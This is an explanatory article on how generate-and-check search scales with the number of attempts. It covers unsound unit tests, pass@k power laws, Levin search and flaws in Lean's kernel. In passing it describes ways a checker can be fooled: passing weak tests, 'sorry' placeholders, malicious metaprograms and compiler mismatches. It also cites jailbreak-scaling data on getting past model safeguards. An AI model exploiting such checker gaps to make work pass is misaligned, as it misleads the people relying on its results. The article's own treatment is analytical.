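# How far search scales when checking is exact, in formal mathematics, games and program synthesis

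## What an exact checker is, and why wrong acceptances cap search

In search by generating and checking, a computer produces many candidate answers and keeps one that passes a check. This suits problems whose answers are hard to find but easier to check, such as a proof of a theorem, a winning line of play in chess, or a program that sorts any list correctly. Chess programs and automated theorem provers relied on search for decades before language models existed. Language models have widened its use, because anyone can ask a model the same question ten thousand times and get a different attempt each time. Computation used this way on a particular problem, after the model's training has ended, is called test-time compute.

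How far such a search scales depends mostly on the check. If the check never passes a wrong answer, extra attempts can only help. But if it passes one even occasionally, more computation cannot raise the search's reliability above a certain limit, which is lowest on the hardest problems.

### The loop and its vocabulary

A generator proposes candidate answers. It may be a language model, sampled with some randomness so that its attempts differ, or the part of a chess program that lists legal moves. A verifier, or checker, accepts or rejects each candidate. A selection rule then determines which accepted candidate to return. The simplest rule is to return the first one and stop.

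The verifier compares candidates with a specification, the formal statement of what counts as an answer. If the task is to factor 91, the specification is two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 91. The verifier checks a candidate by multiplying its two numbers, so it accepts 7 and 13 and rejects 7 and 12. A verifier is *sound* if it never accepts a candidate that fails the specification, and *complete* if it accepts every candidate that meets it. Multiplication is both here, but with larger numbers a time limit can make it incomplete, because multiplying a correct pair of factors may take too long. Neither property is much use alone, since a verifier could be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything.

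A *false positive* is a wrong candidate that the verifier accepts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives an example from an exercise to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. One model wrote a function that also converts every number to an integer, so 2.5 becomes 2. The function passed because the standard tests contained only integers.

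A *false negative* is a correct candidate that the verifier rejects or fails to finish checking. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) found many in CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems. Some of these problems allow several correct outputs, but the tests accept only one. Of 122 problems with known correct Python solutions, 35 had at least one of those solutions fail the tests.

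*Coverage*, also written pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model makes 100 attempts at each of ten problems and gets at least one right answer on six of them, its coverage at 100 attempts is 60%. A problem counts as covered even if no one can tell which attempt is correct, so coverage can be much higher than the share of problems for which a right answer is selected. On a sample of problems from MATH, a benchmark of mathematics questions with short final answers, Brown and colleagues raised the coverage of a small Llama 3 model from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. When majority voting or a learned scoring model selected the answer, the best success rate rose only from 40.50% to 41.41% over the same range. With 10,000 attempts, these methods therefore failed on more than half of the problems that had a correct attempt.

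### Where the ceiling comes from

Take a single problem and assume that attempts are independent of one another. With probability p, an attempt is right and the verifier accepts it. With probability q, it is wrong and the verifier accepts it anyway. Otherwise the verifier rejects it and the search tries again. For the search to end with a right answer on attempt j, the first j − 1 attempts must all have met rejection, so the chance of this is (1 − p − q)^(j−1) · p. Adding up over every j gives the chance that the search ends with a right answer at all:

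p / (p + q)

The budget does not appear in this expression. If the search may make at most k attempts, the chance of a right answer is

[p / (p + q)] · [1 − (1 − p − q)^k]

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the same formula for a search that draws all k candidates first and then picks at random among the accepted ones. The right-hand factor is the chance that the verifier accepts anything, and more attempts push it towards 1. The left-hand factor is the share of acceptances that are right, and more attempts leave it where it was. (Ranking the accepted candidates by some score can do better or worse than a random pick. The limit is then the share of right answers among the very top scores, which is a ceiling again unless the scoring is perfect at the top.)

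With a sound verifier q is 0, the left-hand factor becomes 1, and the chance of success after k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

For any p above zero this climbs to 1, given enough attempts.

False negatives lower p. A verifier that rejects half of all right answers halves p, and if q is 0 the search still succeeds but needs roughly twice as many attempts. This is why Stroebl and colleagues treat false negatives as the lesser problem, except when a verifier rejects every right answer to a problem. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) similarly advises that when candidates are plentiful, an imperfect verifier can miss some right ones as long as its acceptances are reliable. But when q is above 0, a lower p also lowers the ceiling, so a stricter verifier helps only if it cuts wrong acceptances by a larger factor than right ones.

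### A small error rate on a hard problem

Let q be 0.001, so that one attempt in a thousand is a wrong answer that the checker accepts. Most people who write software tests would be very happy with that rate. The table compares this checker with a sound verifier on problems of increasing difficulty.

| Chance p that an attempt is right and accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right (q = 0.001) | Average attempts until the first acceptance (q = 0.001) | Attempts for a 99% chance of success (q = 0) |
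|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 91% | 91 | about 460 |
| 0.001 | 50% | 500 | about 4,600 |
| 0.000001 | about 0.1% | 999 | about 4.6 million |
| 0 | 0% | 1,000 | no number suffices |

At p = 0.000001, the search with the flawed verifier stops after about a thousand attempts and returns an answer that is almost always wrong, because a right answer would take a million attempts on average. To the person running it, this looks like a quick success. At p = 0, every answer the flawed verifier accepts is wrong, whereas a sound verifier would accept nothing and the problem would visibly remain unsolved.

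So q has to be small relative to p. For nine in ten accepted answers to be right, q can be at most a ninth of p, which on the one-in-a-million problem means about one wrong acceptance in nine million attempts. A verifier that is good enough for ordinary exercises can therefore be close to useless on problems that need a million attempts.

Repeated checking can reduce wrong acceptances, but it cannot be relied on to drive q towards zero, because the errors of different checks are rarely independent. If they were independent, two checks that each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing a wrong answer would both pass only one wrong answer in a million. In practice, running a fixed set of tests again normally returns the same verdict, and a different judge often makes the same mistake. Iyengar looked at 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems and found that at least six of eight language-model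 judges accepted a third of them. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of science questions, the same procedure cut wrong acceptances by about a quarter.

Under the formula, a late acceptance on any one problem is as trustworthy as an early one, because earlier failures don't change an attempt's chances. Across many problems, however, late acceptances should be wrong more often, because they come mostly from hard problems, where p is small. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this second prediction with a model that made up to eight attempts per problem and a verifier that compared final answers with a reference. Three mathematics PhDs then graded 100 accepted responses from each of three groups. They judged 28% faulty where the first acceptance came within two attempts,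 35% where it took three or four, and 49% where it took five to eight. This trend matches the prediction, though many of the faults were probably in the reasoning rather than the answer, since the verifier checked only final answers.

A sound verifier is not sufficient by itself. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) explains that when a language model is paired with a bank of critics, soundness comes from the critics, while completeness depends on whether the model can produce the right candidates. Experiments on reasoning and planning puzzles support this. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024), results with a sound verifier improved with each round of feedback and then levelled off below 100%. The remaining failures had to come from the generator. When the model verified its own answers, results were much worse, although on one block-stacking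 puzzle they still improved modestly over a single attempt.

### Code that passes unit tests

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. They are the most familiar verifier that is useful but unsound. In a paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect of this unsoundness on two sets of short Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the verifier and much larger test suites for the same exercises to determine whether programs were actually correct. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval exercise and 50 per MBPP exercise.

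Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the larger suites more often than those from stronger models. For several weak models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was lower than the success rate of GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, on a single unfiltered attempt. No number of attempts could have closed that gap. Much of the effect came from a subset of exercises with poor tests. This fits the formula, because those exercises have a high q.

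They estimate that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, got 87% of its attempts right on easy exercises and 13% on hard ones, and that the tests accepted a quarter of the wrong programs. With these figures, p / (p + q) gives a ceiling of about 96% on the easy exercises and about 37% on the hard ones.

When the harm from a wrong program was set at four times the benefit of a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even when computation was treated as free. Past that point, the problems that still had no accepted program were mostly hard, and another acceptance was more likely to hurt than to help.

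Iyengar reports that the "false-positive rate" on HumanEval, meaning the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, is higher for stronger models, rising from 1.5% for the weak Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The ceiling on search, however, depends on the share of accepted programs that are wrong. A strong model's mistakes may well be subtler and pass the tests more easily, but it makes so few that a smaller share of its accepted programs are wrong.

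### What is exact in proofs, games and verified programs

In formal mathematics, the exact part is the proof check. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which people write statements and proofs that a computer can check. Its kernel, a small program that the whole system relies on for correctness, checks every step of a proof and accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules of the logic. Barring a bug in the checker, an accepted proof does prove the stated theorem, however it was produced. Lean can run out of time on a valid proof, so in practice the check is sound but incomplete.

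In games such as chess and Go, a short computation can determine exactly who won from the final position. But a single win shows only that the moves beat that opponent on that occasion, and they may still have been bad moves. To prove that a position is won, a search must find an answer to every possible defence. This is usually infeasible, so game programs rely on an evaluation function, which estimates how good an unfinished position is and can be wrong.

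For programs, an exact check requires a proof that the program meets its specification on every permitted input. Tests cover only a sample of those inputs. The function that turned 2.5 into 2 passed because no test included a fraction. Since it doesn't return exactly the positive numbers in every list, no valid proof could show that it meets that specification.

In all three settings, soundness is relative to a specification, and it is easy to specify the wrong thing. The false positives that Stroebl and colleagues collected include a function, written by the model Code Llama 7B, that sorts number words but silently drops duplicates. If sorting is specified only as "the output is in order", this function meets the specification, and so does one that always returns an empty list. A sound verifier would correctly accept a proof of either. The specification must also require the output to contain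 the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

A faulty specification can also reject right answers. Brown and colleagues found a school-level word problem whose reference answer was wrong. It was the only problem in their sample on which none of the larger Llama 3 model's 10,000 attempts matched the reference.

Therefore, q = 0 means that the checker never accepts an attempt that violates the specification as written. If attempts are judged by what the specification's author meant, q is the chance that an attempt satisfies the written specification but not the author's intention. If that chance is above zero, the ceiling of p / (p + q) applies again.

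## How the chance of success grows with the number of attempts

With an exact checker and a specification that matches what its author meant, q is 0 and the ceiling of p / (p + q) disappears. That leaves only p, the chance that one attempt is right and accepted. Repeated attempts are then very effective on a single problem, but the share of problems solved across a set grows much more slowly, because p varies enormously from problem to problem and is sometimes close to zero.

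### One problem

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. For small p this is close to e^(−pk), so every further 0.69/p attempts halve the chance of failure. At p = 0.01, it halves every 69 attempts, falling to 37% after 100 attempts, 5% after 300, and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000.

### Ten thousand attempts per problem

*Large Language Monkeys*, by Brown and colleagues, measured how coverage grows with the number of attempts on whole benchmarks. Two Llama 3 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, made 10,000 attempts at each problem in four collections: 128 grade-school word problems from GSM8K, 128 harder problems from MATH, the CodeContests programming problems, and 130 MATH problems written in Lean from MiniF2F. Every attempt at a problem started from the same prompt, with no information from earlier attempts.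 The fifth collection was SWE-bench Lite, a set of reported faults in real software. Each attempt there is a long exchange with editing tools, so the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 made only 250 per problem. To get coverage at a smaller k, the paper calculated the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the full set would include a success.

Coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, rose on all five tasks. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% of the software faults with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time fixed 43% in a single attempt. For 11.3% of the problems, the unit tests used to check the repairs sometimes passed and sometimes failed the same program, but excluding these problems changed the results little.

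On the Lean problems the verdicts were exact and the gains more modest. The curve that Brown and colleagues fitted for the smaller Llama model rises from about 26% with one attempt to about 53% with 10,000, and it misses the measured coverage by about three percentage points on average. On the informal MATH problems, the same model came close to full coverage. The two samples of problems differ, but part of the gap probably comes from what counted as success. A MATH answer is often a small number, which a model can hit by luck. Pythia-160M, a tiny model that got 0.27% of MATH problems right with one attempt, reached 57% with 10,000. Luck of that kind will rarely produce a Lean proof. (Models built for Lean have since done far better than these general-purpose ones.)

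For a fixed amount of computation, the smaller Llama model covered more of the Lean problems than the larger one because it could make many more attempts. The same was true of the word problems, but on CodeContests the larger model almost always covered more. Within a family of models, the coverage curves had much the same shape when plotted against the logarithm of k, with a stronger model's curve shifted sideways. Switching to the stronger model was therefore like multiplying the number of attempts by a constant, as one would expect if it raised every small p by about the same factor.

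On the word problems, which had no exact checker, most of the extra coverage was wasted. Majority voting and reward models (the learned scoring models mentioned earlier) stopped improving at around 100 attempts according to the body of the paper, and at several hundred according to the abstract. Voting stops improving because a right answer that turns up once in a thousand attempts will never be the most common one, whereas Lean can confirm a correct proof that appears only once.

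### Why failures over a benchmark fall as a power law

On most of these benchmarks, the negative logarithm of coverage roughly followed a power law in k, shrinking by about the same factor each time k was multiplied by ten. When coverage is high, this quantity almost equals the share of problems still unsolved (at 95% coverage it is 0.051), so that share also falls roughly as a power law. The power law fitted the Lean problems worst.

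The power law was odd because failure on each problem should fall exponentially with the number of attempts, which is much faster than any power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reexamined the data for the Pythia models on 128 MATH problems. Failure fell exponentially on each problem, as expected, and only the average over problems followed a power law.

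Schaeffer and colleagues explain the slow fall in the average failure rate by the mixture of easy and hard problems. If p is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, a problem with p = 0.1 is almost certainly solved after 100 attempts, while one with p = 0.0001 has only about a 1% chance of being solved. After k attempts, most of the remaining failures come from problems whose p is around 1/k or less. Further attempts solve the easiest of these and leave the harder ones, so the average failure rate falls more and more slowly. How slowly it falls depends on how many problems have a tiny p. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, for large k, the failure rate falls as k^(−a) if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(a−1). The converse also holds under mild conditions.

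The Beta distribution makes the calculation easy. It has two parameters, a and b, and gives p the density

f(p) = p^(a−1) · (1 − p)^(b−1) / B(a, b)

where B(a, b) is the number that makes the total probability 1. When a is below 1, problems pile up near p = 0. The unsolved share after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k over this distribution. Multiplying f(p) by (1 − p)^k only raises the exponent of (1 − p) from b − 1 to b + k − 1, so the integral is another value of the same function B:

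U(k) = B(a, b + k) / B(a, b) = [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] · [Γ(b + k) / Γ(a + b + k)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For large k the second bracket approaches k^(−a), and so

U(k) ≈ [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] · k^(−a)

The parameter b affects only the constant in front. If a and b are both 1, every value of p is equally likely, U(k) is exactly 1/(k + 1), and halving the failures takes about twice as many attempts.

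With a = 0.3 and b = 1, the benchmark is not especially hard, since the average p is 23% and half the problems have a p of about 10% or more. But an eighth of them have a p below one in a thousand. The constant is about 0.897, so 22.5% of problems remain unsolved after 100 attempts and 11.3% after 1,000. Halving the unsolved share takes about ten times as many attempts, because 2^(1/0.3) is about 10.

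An exact checker reduces the computation somewhat, since the search can stop working on a problem as soon as it has an accepted answer. In this example, the search makes an average of about 160 attempts per problem when the limit is 1,000, and about 810 when the limit is 10,000. Raising the limit this way halves the failures and takes about five times as much computation.

A benchmark without very hard problems should not show a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues found such a case in data on jailbreaking, where people or programs try many variants of a prompt to get past a model's safeguards. The attacker's failures fell as a power law against most models, but faster against Llama 3 8B. Every prompt had succeeded against that model at least once within the budget, so no near-impossible prompts slowed the average down.

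The next benchmark may not have the mixture of problem difficulties that produces a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws are common partly because people design benchmarks with a spread of difficulty, and partly because tidy curves get more attention. The exponent describes a particular model on a particular set of problems, and there's no reason to expect it to hold for a different model or set.

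### Problems with no chance of success

If 5% of the problems have p = 0 and the other 95% follow the same Beta distribution as before, the unsolved share becomes 0.05 + 0.95 · U(k), which never falls below 5%.

| Attempts per problem | Unsolved, p from Beta(0.3, 1) | Unsolved, with 5% of problems at p = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 78.1% |
| 10 | 44.1% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 22.5% | 26.4% |
| 1,000 | 11.3% | 15.7% |
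| 10,000 | 5.7% | 10.4% |
| 100,000 | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.4% | 6.4% |

With the floor, halving the failures left after 1,000 attempts takes about 80 times as many attempts instead of ten times, and no number of attempts will halve them again. The impossible problems also take a growing share of the computation as the limit on attempts rises, because the search always runs to the limit on them. At a limit of 100,000 attempts, they take more than half of it.

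The floor is hard to predict from results at fewer attempts. A power law fitted to only the 26.4% and the 15.7% has an exponent of about 0.22. Extended to a million attempts, it predicts that 3.3% of problems will remain unsolved, about half the true figure.

Brown and colleagues point out that a model that gives every possible text some probability would reach full coverage with unlimited attempts. But p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is exactly zero if the statement to be proved is false, if the shortest proof is longer than the model is allowed to write, or if the checker runs out of time on every valid proof. Even when p is above zero, it can be too small for repeated attempts to help. If a theorem has only one proof, of 50 steps, and the model has a one-in-ten chance of finding each step, p is 10^(−50).

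Experiments can't easily distinguish a p of zero from a very small one, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. None of the eight Pythia models solved any CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts at each, which Brown and colleagues tentatively attribute to a lack of code in the training data. Ten thousand failures on one problem don't show that p is zero, because they are compatible with a p of about 0.0003. They do show that a few thousand more attempts are unlikely to help, though a better generator might.

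### Forecasting large budgets from small ones

Later work did not dispute that coverage rises with more attempts, but it gave reasons to be wary of extrapolating from a few points. The usual method was to measure coverage at small k, plot it on logarithmic axes, fit a straight line and extend it. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) describe several problems with this method in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. The points on the line come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and some are much noisier than others. The data may not follow a power law, and even when they do, the law may hold only at values of k larger than anyone has measured. If the failure rate is the sum of a large term that shrinks quickly and a small one that shrinks slowly, a short experiment mostly measures the large term, but the small one eventually dominates in a long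 search. In the extreme case, the small term doesn't shrink and the failure rate has a floor.

Schaeffer and colleagues had already proposed estimating the distribution of p and calculating the curve from it. On simulated data, the error in the exponent was about a tenth of that from the straight-line method. Kazdan and colleagues found that Schaeffer's method was biased because the way it grouped problems by success rate put too much weight near p = 0. They instead fitted a Beta distribution directly to the number of successes and attempts on each problem, and used more of their attempts on problems that had rarely or never been solved, since those determine the curve at large k. With 10,000 attempts in total, they predicted the coverage measured with 10,000 attempts on every problem much more accurately than earlier methods did.

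The method assumes that each problem has a fixed chance p of being solved on any one attempt, with p strictly between 0 and 1. Its forecasts therefore always approach 100% coverage as attempts increase, and it cannot represent a floor of the kind in the table. The assumption also fails for searches in which the generator uses the checker's feedback to revise its answer, as many Lean provers do, because one attempt then changes the chances of the next.

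### Levin's universal search

The quality of a model limits how well sampling from it works. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a search that needs no model, provided that the checker is exact. For any type of problem whose answers the checker can verify, this search is as fast as the best possible program, up to a constant factor.

The search runs every program side by side, giving a program n bits long a 2^(−n) share of the computing time. (No program can be the beginning of another, so the shares add up to no more than 1.) The checker examines each candidate answer that a program prints, and the search stops at the first one it accepts. If some n-bit program would find an answer and have it checked in t steps, that program finishes when the search as a whole has taken about 2^n · t steps, and nobody has to know in advance which program it is. If the program solves every instance of a type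 of problem, such as factoring whole numbers, its length stays the same as the numbers grow, so 2^n is a constant.

Levin's search is especially vulnerable to a flawed checker because it gives most of its time to short programs, and most of their output is useless. With an unsound checker, it effectively searches for the simplest program that the checker wrongly accepts. If the checker tests only whether a list is in order, for example, the search will find a program that always returns an empty list long before it finds one that sorts.

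The constant makes the method useless in practice. A program of 20 characters takes 160 bits, which makes the constant 2^160, or about 1.5 × 10^48. A computer that had performed 10^18 steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10^35 steps by now. A program that could find interesting proofs would surely be much longer than 20 characters, and every additional bit doubles the constant.

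Levin's search is closely related to repeated sampling. The chance of writing a particular n-bit program by tossing a coin for each bit is 2^(−n), so 2^n corresponds to 1/p, the expected number of attempts when a model has probability p of succeeding on each one. Levin's search has a nonzero chance of solving every solvable problem, but it would take too long to finish even a school exercise. A language model has a much larger p on the problems that people care about.

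### What complexity theory says about finding and checking

Nobody has proved that finding an answer is harder in general than checking one, though it seems natural to think so. Complexity theory, the study of how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, makes the question precise using two classes of problems. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Whether the two classes are the same is still an open question.

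The standard example is 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula combines many conditions on three variables each, and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true or false for every variable satisfies them all. Checking one choice takes a single pass through the formula, but n variables allow 2^n choices. If 3-SAT had a polynomial-time method, every other problem in NP would have one too, because each can be translated into 3-SAT. Levin's search would then already find the evidence for every "yes" answer in polynomial time, but with a constant factor too large for practical use.

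A proof that P and NP differ would mean that every method is slow on some instances of 3-SAT, but most instances that arise in practice could still be easy. Being able to check a solution quickly also doesn't guarantee that a search will find one quickly.

The exponential time hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, holds that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. OpenAI announced a disproof in October 2026, with a Lean proof. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow considered it safe to assume that the hypothesis is false, though he had not verified the proof himself. A news report of 7 November, *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026), said experts had not yet reached a verdict. The claimed algorithm takes more than polynomial time, and Fortnow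 notes that it gives nothing new for NP problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

Formal proofs fit the same framework if one limits their length. Whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols is a question in NP, as long as checking a proof takes polynomial time, and for the usual systems of logic it is as hard as 3-SAT. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that, without the limit, no algorithm can decide for every statement whether it has a proof. So no general formula can give a safe upper limit on the length of a statement's shortest proof. If a search has failed for a year, the statement may be false, or it may be true with a proof a little longer than any the search has tried.

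## How Lean checks a proof, and where its checkers have failed

A proof found by search is only as reliable as the program that accepted it, which in Lean is the kernel. A kernel bug matters most when the statement has no proof, because the search can then end only if the kernel accepts an invalid proof.

### From source text to proof term

Lean builds the natural numbers from zero and a function called succ, which gives the next number. Two rules define addition: n + 0 is n, and n + succ m is succ (n + m). A very short theorem restates the second rule:

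`theorem add_succ (n m : Nat) : n + succ m = succ (n + m) := rfl`

The equation is the statement, and `rfl` is the whole proof. The name is short for reflexivity, the principle that everything equals itself.

Lean first passes this text to the elaborator, a large program that fills in whatever the author left out. It works out, for example, that + means addition of natural numbers here, and which equation `rfl` has to prove. The result is a proof term, an expression in Lean's core language with nothing left implicit. Slightly simplified, it is

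`fun n m => Eq.refl (succ (n + m))`

This is a function that takes two numbers, n and m, and returns a proof that succ (n + m) equals itself.

The kernel checks the term much as a compiler checks that a program never adds a number to a word. Every expression in Lean has a type. The type of 7 is Nat, and the type of a proof is the statement it proves. So the kernel works out the type of the proof term and compares it with the theorem's statement. Here the type is succ (n + m) = succ (n + m), while the statement has n + succ m on the left. The kernel applies the second rule of addition to n + succ m, gets succ (n + m), and accepts the proof because the type and the statement match.

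Expressions that become identical through this kind of computation are *definitionally equal*. Many true equations need more than computation to prove. For example, `rfl` does not prove 0 + n = n, because the rules of addition depend on whether the second number is zero or a successor, and n could be either, so the proof needs induction. When a user defines a type by listing the ways to build its members, as with zero and succ, the kernel generates an induction rule for it, called a recursor. Several of the bugs found in 2026 were in the code that handles such definitions.

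Longer proofs usually consist of tactics, which are commands such as "simplify this" or "use induction on n". Each tactic is a program that writes a piece of the proof term, and the kernel checks only the finished term. A faulty tactic or a language model guessing at random therefore can't get an invalid proof accepted, as long as the kernel rejects bad terms. The elaborator also has its own type checker. Mario Carneiro, who wrote one of the alternative checkers for Lean, described the kernel in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024) as a kind of backup in case the much bigger elaborator has a bug.

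Even the tiny theorem add_succ takes up 572 lines when exported in a format that separate programs can check, as James Hanson noted in a discussion thread, Breitner's *Lean Kernel Arena* (2026). The export includes every definition that the theorem uses, down to those of numbers and equality.

### Axioms, placeholders and compiled calculations

A proof can also use axioms, which are statements that the kernel accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones. `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type that has at least one. `Quot.sound` applies when a new type is built by treating different objects as the same, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as one number, and it makes the corresponding elements of the new type equal. Together, the three axioms imply that every statement is either true or false.

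Users can declare more axioms, including false ones, so the kernel's acceptance means only that the theorem follows from the axioms its proof uses. A careful reader will check which axioms those are with the command `#print axioms`.

The word `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. Lean accepts it as a proof of any statement, but prints a warning and adds an extra axiom to the list of axioms the proof depends on. This is useful for sketching a long argument before filling in the details. But a search that counted every file that compiles without an error as a success would accept `sorry` as a solution to every problem.

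Some statements can be proved by calculation alone, such as the claim that a particular large number is prime. The tactic `decide` makes the kernel do the calculation, which is slow because the kernel works through the definitions step by step. `native_decide` compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it, and records the outcome as a new axiom. This is much faster, but the theorem then also relies on the compiler and the hand-written fast versions of many basic functions to match the logical definitions.

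In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits described a mismatch between the logical definition of a Lean string-slicing function and its compiled version (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). For certain extreme inputs, the logical definition gave an empty string and the compiled version gave the entire original string, so it was possible to prove that the same string was both empty and not empty. Any statement can be proved from a contradiction, and the company used this one to write a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean's editor marked as correct. The flaw affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers fixed a related memory error about three hours after the report, and the mismatch itself five days after the report.

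The kernel was not at fault here. `#print axioms` listed a fourth axiom, which `native_decide` had added, so a search that allows only the three standard axioms would have rejected the proof.

### Comparator and the independent checkers

A Lean file can contain metaprograms, such as tactics, that run while Lean processes the file. Anyone can write new ones, and they run in the same process as the kernel, so a malicious one can interfere with the check. Someone can also cheat without interfering with the kernel by changing the problem, for example by redefining a symbol in the statement.

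Lean's developers recommend a tool called Comparator for checking proofs that may be dishonest. The person who sets the problem writes a challenge file with the statement but no proof. Comparator checks that the submission proves this same statement and uses only permitted axioms. It also exports the proof as plain data and has a kernel check the data in a separate process, out of reach of the submission's metaprograms. An older tool, lean4checker, reruns the kernel on a compiled file, but Jason Rute pointed out in Breitner's thread that it doesn't check the axioms and wouldn't detect that a file was missing the theorem it was supposed to prove.

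By default, comparator uses the official kernel, so a bug in that kernel can still let a bad proof through. Independent checkers are separate programs that do the kernel's job on exported proofs. Joachim Breitner runs a public comparison of them, the Lean Kernel Arena, which had 36 entries in late November 2026. Its tests consisted of 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones and 30 corner cases where either verdict is acceptable. The table gives results for the official kernel and four others. The times are for checking Mathlib, Lean's main library of formal mathematics.

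| Checker | Language | Invalid proofs rejected | Valid proofs accepted | Processor time for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | 97 | 150 | 34 minutes |
| nanoda | Rust | 97 | 148 (2 declined) | 16 minutes |
| lean4lean | Lean | 97 | 143 (7 wrongly rejected) | 40 minutes |
| con-leche | Lean | 94 (3 declined) | 144 (6 declined) | 17 minutes |
| con-ron | Rust | 94 (3 declined) | 144 (6 declined) | 10 minutes |

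None of the five checkers accepted an invalid proof. Nanoda, by Chris Bailey, is the main external checker, and its chief benefit is that it shares no code with the official kernel. Carneiro wrote lean4lean in Lean, which makes it possible to prove theorems about the checker. Con-leche and con-ron are faster than the official kernel, and con-ron is more than three times as fast. These two declined the same nine tests and agreed on all 30 corner cases, many of which the official kernel decided differently. They most likely share a design, so running both probably adds little to running one.

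### Valid proofs that the checkers turn away

Checking whether two expressions are definitionally equal can take an enormous amount of computation. Anyone running a search therefore sets a time limit, and a valid proof that exceeds it becomes a false negative. Whether a proof exceeds the limit depends on the checker as well as the proof. One valid test in the Lean Kernel Arena takes the official kernel 14 seconds and another checker, nano-lean, about a thousandth of a second. With a ten-second limit, the official kernel would time out on this proof.

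Other limits have the same effect. Until August 2026 the kernel stopped when it ran out of stack, the memory a program uses to track nested calculations. The size of the stack varies, so a proof could pass on one computer and fail on another. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), the kernel now uses a fixed limit that the user can raise. Nanoda also has a fixed stack size, which the arena had to raise from 16 to 256 megabytes because it was too small for some of the arena's tests, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*. Since late August the official kernel has also limited each whole number to 128 megabytes, unless the user raises that limit.

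Even without limits, the kernel would reject some valid proofs because its test for definitional equality is incomplete. The test can confirm that a equals b and that b equals c, yet fail to confirm that a equals c. The seven valid proofs that lean4lean rejected include a 1.5-gigabyte export that the official kernel accepts after 11 minutes.

Timeouts, like other false negatives, matter most when they affect every proof the generator can find. If all of those proofs depend on a heavy calculation, the chance p that an attempt succeeds could be zero with a ten-second limit and quite high with a ten-minute one. Recording timeouts separately from rejections allows a second run to give more time to the proofs that timed out.

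### Proofs of False

In Lean, False is a statement that has no proof. Every other statement follows from it, so if Lean accepted a proof of False, anyone could use it to prove anything. People who test proof assistants for soundness bugs therefore try to prove False.

In March 2026 Stérin used the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to find seven proofs of False in Rocq, an older proof assistant with a similar logic, and some in unofficial checkers for Lean. The search found none in Lean's official kernel. Soundness bugs had already turned up in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, according to *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on the blog Machine Logic.

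Four months later, Patrick Hulin found a bug in Lean's official kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug let a metaprogram make the kernel accept a proof of False, and Lean's developers released a fix on 22 July. The practical consequences were small. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the metaprogram had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it could already subvert proof checking in more direct ways, and the bug did not affect comparator.

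The next bug let Lean's kernel accept an invalid proof. It came to light through a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which Ramana Kumar produced in Lean with AI assistance and published on 25 July. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. The "disproof" contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of False and reported the bug as issue #14576. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour and released it the same day, in the version covered by the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026).

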